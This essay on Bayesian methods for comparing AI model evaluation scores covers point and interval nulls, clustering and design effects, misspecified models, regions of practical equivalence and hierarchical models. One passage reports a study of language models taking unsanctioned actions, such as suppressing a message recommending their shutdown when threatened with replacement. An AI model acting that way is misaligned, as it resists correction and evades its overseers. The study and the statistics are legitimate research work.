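*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) separates several claims that researchers often treat as the same. One is that the data fit some nonzero effect better than an effect of exactly zero, which a Bayes factor with a point null addresses. Another is that the effect is too small to matter, and a third is that someone should act on it. In the paper's example, a school district decides that a reading app must raise scores by at least 0.2 standard deviations to be worth buying. If a huge trial gave the result in the first row of the table, the district would have overwhelming evidence that the app raises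 scores, but it would also have good reason not to buy the app, because the effect would fall short of 0.2.

### Why test for exact equality?

Benavoli, Corani and colleagues (2016), in *Time for a Change*, argue that no two classifiers (programs that sort examples into categories) have exactly the same accuracy. If so, the null hypothesis of equal accuracy is false before anyone collects data, and a large enough test will reject it. They direct this argument at p-values, but it applies equally to a Bayes factor with a point null.

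Exact equality is plausible in a few cases, such as when a company wants to check whether a provider has silently replaced the model behind a product name, or whether new software for running a model has left its answers unchanged. There seems to be little reason to expect exact equality between models from two different companies.

Campbell and Gustafson (2022), in *Bayes factors and posterior estimation*, point out that researchers often make conflicting assumptions when they report a Bayes factor alongside a credible interval. In their example, a coin lands heads 60 times in 100 tosses. With a uniform prior on the coin's bias, BF10 is 0.91, which slightly favours a fair coin. But the usual 95% credible interval (the range that contains 95% of the posterior probability) runs from 0.502 to 0.691 and excludes 0.5. Someone who reads the Bayes factor as slight support for a fair coin is treating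 the two hypotheses as equally probable beforehand, while the interval is calculated on the assumption that the coin is biased.

The conflict disappears if both calculations use the same prior odds. With even odds, the posterior probability that the coin is fair is 52%, the estimated chance of heads falls from 0.598 to 0.547, and the interval becomes 0.500 to 0.676. Campbell and Gustafson recommend reporting such an estimate alongside any Bayes factor. When the factor against the null is enormous, the null has almost no posterior probability, so the two kinds of estimate are almost the same.

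### When zero stands for "negligible"

Defenders of the point null reply that it needn't be literally true. It can stand for all the differences too small to matter, which an interval null would include explicitly. This reply has mathematical support, since the Bayes factor for an interval null approaches the one for the point null as the interval shrinks towards zero. Both *baymedr* (2019), which presents software for testing whether treatments are equivalent, and *Bayes Factor Testing of Linear and Nonlinear Effects* (2026) explain this result.

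The approximation fails in large samples. Suppose differences of up to ε = 0.1 standard deviations are negligible. The Bayes factor for "not negligible" against "negligible" is the odds of the first after seeing the data divided by the odds before:

$$BF_{10}^{(\varepsilon)} = \frac{P(|\delta|>\varepsilon\mid\text{data})}{P(|\delta|\le\varepsilon\mid\text{data})}\Big/\frac{P(|\delta|>\varepsilon)}{P(|\delta|\le\varepsilon)}$$

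The table uses the default Cauchy prior and an observed d of 0.05 in every row, so the observed difference is always negligible.

| Scores per model | BF10, point null | BF10, interval null |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| 500 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 0.51 | 0.0006 |
| 50,000 | 3 × 10¹¹ | about 10⁻¹⁶ |

With 50 scores per model, the two Bayes factors are similar. With 50,000, the Bayes factor against the point null is in the hundreds of billions, while the one in favor of the interval null is even larger.

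The point null is a good substitute only while the standard error of d is large compared with ε. The two are equal at about 2/ε² scores per model, which is 200 here. Psychology experiments with a few dozen participants per group are below that number, but many benchmarks are far above it. The defence is therefore much weaker for comparisons between models than in psychology, where the default test became popular.

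An interval null has its own problems. The default prior puts only 9% of its probability between −0.1 and 0.1. If a huge sample gives a d of exactly 0.1, the posterior is split evenly between "negligible" and "not negligible", but the Bayes factor favours "negligible" by 10 to 1. Reporting the posterior probability as well would help keep the label "strong evidence" from misleading readers. Very narrow intervals also cause numerical problems. According to *Bayes Factor Testing of Linear and Nonlinear Effects*, estimates from random draws become inaccurate when few or none fall inside the interval.

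### 5,000 scores from 50 prompts

So far, we have assumed that the scores are independent. Suppose instead that each model's 5,000 scores in the running example come from 100 answers to each of 50 prompts. Some prompts are harder than others, so answers to the same prompt tend to get similar scores. If the correlation between scores on the same prompt is 0.5, half of the variance in scores comes from differences between prompts.

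The **design effect** is the factor by which this correlation increases the variance of the mean. For *m* answers per prompt with a correlation of ρ, it is

$$1+(m-1)\rho = 1+99\times 0.5 = 50.5$$

Dividing the number of scores by the design effect gives the effective sample size, 5,000/50.5, or about 99. Cohen's d is still 0.5, but with 99 independent scores per model the default Bayes factor is about 45. Treating all 5,000 scores as independent gives a Bayes factor of about 10¹³⁰.

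Asking for more answers to each prompt barely helps, because the effective sample size can't exceed 100, the number of prompts divided by ρ. Ten answers per prompt would already give 91, so the other 90 add very little. With 5,000 different prompts and one answer to each, the effective sample size would be 5,000.

An analyst can also treat the 50 prompt averages as the data, and pair them if both models answered the same prompts. Suppose that the prompts' true average scores for the two models have a correlation of 0.8:

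| Analysis | Standard error of the gap | t | BF10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 scores per model, treated as independent | 0.004 | 25 | 7 × 10¹²⁹ |
| 50 prompt averages per model, different prompts | 0.028 | 3.5 | 42 |
| 50 prompt averages per model, same prompts, paired | 0.013 | 7.7 | 2 × 10⁷ |

(The second row gives 42 instead of 45 because the test has fewer degrees of freedom.) Pairing recovers a good deal of evidence, but not the other 120 or so zeros in the Bayes factor, which came from counting the same prompts repeatedly.

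All three analyses are meant for claims about prompts *like* these 50. The standard error of the gap would be only 0.003 for a claim about these 50 alone, but such a claim is rarely of interest.

### Clustering in real benchmarks

Questions can also be related when each has a different text. Miller discusses reading tests with several questions about each passage, and MGSM, which has the same 250 maths problems in ten languages. For such benchmarks he recommends clustered standard errors. If $D_{i,c}$ is the difference between two models' scores on question *i* in cluster *c*, and $\bar{D}$ is the average difference over all *n* questions, the clustered and paired standard error is

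$$SE_{A-B} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c\Big(\sum_i (D_{i,c}-\bar{D})\Big)^2}$$

The formula adds up the deviations within each cluster before squaring them, so deviations in the same direction accumulate, while unrelated ones tend to cancel out. It doesn't require an estimate of ρ or clusters of equal size, but it does need a reasonable number of clusters.

Miller calculated ordinary and clustered standard errors for single models on three benchmarks. Squaring the ratio between them gives the design effect:

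| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered ÷ ordinary standard error | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 9.3 | about 1,030 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 1.2 | about 2,900 |
| MGSM (maths) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 3.5 | about 710 |

DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H, but its effective sample size is only about a third of RACE-H's. Clustering shrinks large Bayes factors the most, because the logarithm of a large Bayes factor is roughly proportional to the sample size. DROP's design effect would reduce an unpaired Bayes factor of 10²⁷ to about 60.

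A recent dispute shows how clustering can affect conclusions about language models. GSM-Symbolic, a 2025 benchmark paper, turned 100 school maths problems into templates and made 50 variants of each by changing names and numbers. It tested 25 models, found that accuracy consistently fell on the variants, and took this as a sign that the models lacked genuine reasoning.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models. They used a regression that gives each template its own difficulty, and refitted it to 2,000 data sets made by resampling whole templates. Only 8 of the 20 models showed a significant change, even before correcting for the number of models. The variants also contained larger numbers than the original problems, and four of the eight changes were no longer significant after accounting for this.

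The other 12 models may also have been affected, because a test with only 100 original problems could easily miss a modest decline. However, the consistency across models is weaker evidence than it looks, because all the models answered the same 100 originals. If those happened to be easier than their variants, every model would tend to score lower on the variants.

### When the assumed distribution is wrong

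A statistical model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters matches the process that produced the data, as when it treats related scores as independent. Jewson notes in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) that more data reduce the influence of a poor prior but generally don't fix a wrong model of the data. The posterior settles on the parameter values that bring the model closest to that process, and its width no longer reflects how much the estimate would vary between repeated samples.

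Bayes factors can be badly overconfident under these conditions. In *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, Yang and Zhu (2018) imagine tossing a fair coin to compare the hypotheses that it lands heads 40% of the time and 60% of the time. Both are equally wrong, so an ideal method would stay undecided. But after 1,000 tosses, random variation gives one hypothesis or the other a posterior probability above 99% in 73% of cases, and after a million tosses, in 99% of cases.

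With enough data, the Bayes factor favors whichever hypothesis is closer to the truth, but before then it can strongly favor the worse one. For example, suppose a fair coin is tossed 1,000 times, and the two hypotheses are that it lands heads 42% of the time and 60% of the time. The 60% hypothesis is further from the truth, but it still gets more than 99% of the probability in about 15% of such experiments.

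When scores have two peaks, a Bayes factor can also strongly favor one of two equally wrong means. Suppose a model almost completely solves or fails each task, scoring 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.4. An analyst assumes a normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.2 and compares a mean of 0.6 with a mean of 0.4, each 0.1 from the true mean. Each score of 0.9 multiplies the Bayes factor by e², or 7.4, and each score of 0.1 divides it by 7.4. After 100 scores, there is a 76% chance that the factor favors one of the two means by more than 100 to 1. With the correct standard deviation of 0.4, the chance is still 37%.

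The default t-test is less vulnerable because it estimates the standard deviation from the data. With hundreds of independent scores, two peaks alone barely affect it. They are still a warning sign, because they often mean that the items fall into groups, such as topics that a model has or hasn't mastered, and that scores within a group are correlated. The shape of the distribution also matters more when the Bayes factor is extreme, because the factor's size then depends on the far tails of the assumed distribution.

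*When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (Oelrich, Ding and colleagues, 2020) found overconfidence in published research. A well-known economics study had compared nine models of the economy and given one of them a posterior probability of 99%. Oelrich and colleagues repeated the comparison on 1,000 resampled data sets. In 35% of them, some model had a probability above 99%, but five different models won at least once. They also reanalysed a brain-imaging study that had given a probability of 100% to sound entering a network through one region. A fair number of the resampled data sets gave conclusive evidence for a different region.

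They then worked out that, for regression models, the Bayes factor varies most between samples when the models give very different approximations of the truth, when each has a lot of flexibility that the other lacks, and when both underestimate the variability of the data. Treating 5,000 related scores as independent resembles the last cause, because it makes the average look much less variable than it is.

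One repair is to raise the likelihood to a power *w* below 1, which makes the data count for less. In the example with 50 prompts, a *w* of 1/50.5 makes 5,000 scores count as 99. Jewson cautions that a single *w* can't in general correct the uncertainty of every parameter at once. A comment on the 2024 blog post *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, which has the same title as the paper, suggests BayesBag, which averages the posterior over many resampled data sets. For clustered evaluations, resampling whole prompts or passages would make sense. Even without averaging, resampling is a useful check on an enormous Bayes factor because it shows whether a slightly different set of prompts would have reversed the result.

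### Regions of practical equivalence

Benavoli and colleagues propose replacing the test for exact equality with a region of practical equivalence, a range of differences too small to matter. For classifier accuracy, they suggest ±1 percentage point. The analyst estimates the difference and calculates how much of the posterior lies below, inside and above the region. If more than 95% lies in one of these three places, the analyst concludes that the difference does too. Otherwise the comparison is undecided.

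Benavoli and colleagues tested this on five classifiers and 54 data sets, which gave 540 comparisons. Each comparison used 100 accuracy differences from cross-validation, which repeatedly splits a data set into training and test parts. The training parts overlap, so the 100 results are correlated. After the correction they use, the results are equivalent to only about eight independent ones. On one data set, the correction reduces the t statistic for an accuracy gap of 1.9 points from 12.3 to 3.5.

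| Result of the significance test | Practically different | Practically equivalent | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant (199 comparisons) | 142 | 6 | 51 |
| Not significant (341 comparisons) | 0 | 74 | 267 |

Significance was a fairly good guide to practical differences in these data, since 71% of the significant results passed the stricter test. The method could establish equivalence for only 22% of the non-significant results, so a lack of significance did not reliably indicate equivalence. With larger test sets, I would expect more of the significant differences to be negligible.

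The main difficulty is choosing the region. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) also uses ±1 point, but acknowledges that no limits are uniquely correct. One point is a small change at 50% accuracy, whereas going from 98% to 99% halves the errors. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a guide to checking models that grade other models' answers, mentions a common default of ±0.1 standard deviations. Like the default prior for the Bayes factor, this range covers a smaller raw gap when each score averages several answers. A region based on the smallest difference that would change a decision avoids this problem.

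Establishing equivalence also takes a lot of data. For two models that each pass about half the items, an unpaired comparison needs roughly 19,000 items per model to put 95% of the posterior within ±1 point, even if the observed gap is exactly zero. A paired comparison would need about half as many items if the models' scores had a correlation of 0.5, but few benchmarks are even that large.

*Connecting Bayes factor and the Region of Practical Equivalence (ROPE) Procedure* (2019) describes a stricter version of the rule, which accepts equivalence only if the whole highest-density interval (the narrowest range containing, say, 95% of the posterior) lies inside the region. This can leave a comparison undecided even when slightly more than 95% of the posterior is inside.

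### Hierarchical models

Averaging answers by prompt handles one level of grouping, but evaluations often have several. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework from the UK AI Security Institute for data in which repeated attempts belong to items, items to subdomains, and subdomains to domains. A hierarchical model estimates the variation at every level at once, so an analyst doesn't have to average out most of that variation first.

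It also uses partial pooling, which moves estimates based on little data towards the overall average. Suppose a model averages 0.80 on the 10 items of one domain and 0.60 across all domains. If the standard deviation is 0.05 between domains and 0.20 between items in the same domain, the weight on the domain's own average is

$$\frac{n}{n+0.20^2/0.05^2} = \frac{10}{10+16} \approx 0.38$$

The estimate for the domain is then about 0.68. With 100 items, it would be 0.77. This protects against declaring a model the best at chemistry, for example, because of ten lucky answers. It can also make a real weakness in a small domain look milder than it is, which matters if the domain is dangerous.

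Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires the analyst to choose priors and check that the sampling algorithm has worked properly, which they rate as the hardest part. Their criticism of t-tests is too harsh in places. For instance, they say that a t-test doesn't quantify the uncertainty of its estimate, although it comes with a confidence interval.

They also suggest inferring a difference when two credible intervals don't overlap. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues recommend the same rule in *Don’t Pass@𝑘*, which gives simple formulas for estimating success rates from repeated answers. The rule is too strict. In the running example with 50 scores per model, the intervals are about 0.64 to 0.76 for A and 0.54 to 0.66 for B. They overlap, yet t is 2.5 and the interval for the gap excludes zero. An interval for the gap is a better guide, and Hariri and colleagues provide a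 formula for one. Their intervals apply only to the fixed set of questions.

In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) used the HiBayES software for a much larger study of why language models take actions people wouldn't approve of, such as suppressing a message that recommends shutting them down. They collected more than 600,000 samples from 23 models in 11 simulated settings, and randomly varied 12 features of each setting. Six were strategic, such as a threat to replace the model, and six were not, such as the date. The two groups predicted the behaviour about equally well.

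With that many samples, a point-null Bayes factor could be enormous for a feature that hardly matters. Järviniemi and colleagues instead report effect sizes as odds ratios with 95% intervals, which compare the odds of the behaviour with and without a feature. Rises from 1% to 5% and from 50% to 54% are both four percentage points, but the first has an odds ratio of 5.2 and the second 1.2. For rare harmful behaviour, the odds ratio seems closer to what people care about, as long as the report also gives the rates.

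### When equal averages hide rare failures

Cohen's d and the default Bayes factor compare means, and two models can have the same mean but very different worst cases. Suppose models A and B each average 0.70 over 5,000 independent scores. A's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.20. B fails completely in 1% of cases, scoring 0, and its other scores follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation and a slightly higher mean. Cohen's d is zero, and the default Bayes factor favours equal means by about 44 to 1.

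Comparing the failure counts leads to a very different conclusion, because B has 50 failures and A has none. With uniform priors on the failure rates, the Bayes factor in favor of different rates is about 5 × 10¹¹. Both Bayes factors are correct because the models have equal means but different failure rates.

A test that compares whole distributions may not detect a rare tail. A common one is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which Długosz and colleagues used to compare the sizes of the numbers in the maths problems. At each value, the test compares the share of each group that lies at or below that value, and the test statistic is the largest gap. That gap was 0.12 for the maths problems. For A and B it would be about 0.01, but with 5,000 scores per model, a gap must be about 0.027 to be significant. An evaluator who worries about rare failures should therefore define a failure in advance and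 compare the failure rates directly.

Statistical models designed for graded scores can also miss the problem. For scores from 1 to 10, Dubois and colleagues recommend an ordered logistic model, which treats each score as a range on a hidden continuous scale. This is more realistic than a bell curve, but the basic version represents the difference between two machine-learning models as a single shift along the hidden scale. If one machine-learning model gets more of both the highest and the lowest scores than the other, the estimated shift can be close to zero.

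Rare failures are also hard to observe. If A has no failures in 5,000 independent answers, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.06% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). If those answers came from only 50 prompts and the effective sample size were 99, the limit would be about 3%. Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no unsanctioned behaviour in the first versions of their settings, so they had to change the settings to produce some. They warn that this can bias later comparisons. If researchers keep adjusting a scenario that contains a threat until the model misbehaves, and only then remove the threat, misbehaviour will probably decline even if the threat had no effect. To reduce this bias, they tested their adjustments on randomly chosen models and versions of each setting.

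Clustering can also change the evidence about failures. If each model gave 100 answers to each of 50 prompts, all 50 of B's failures might come from a single prompt. B would have a real weakness on that prompt, where it fails half the time and A never does. But only 1 of the 50 prompts would cause failures in B, compared with none in A. With uniform priors, the Bayes factor for a difference falls from 5 × 10¹¹ when counting answers to 0.08 when counting prompts that cause failures.
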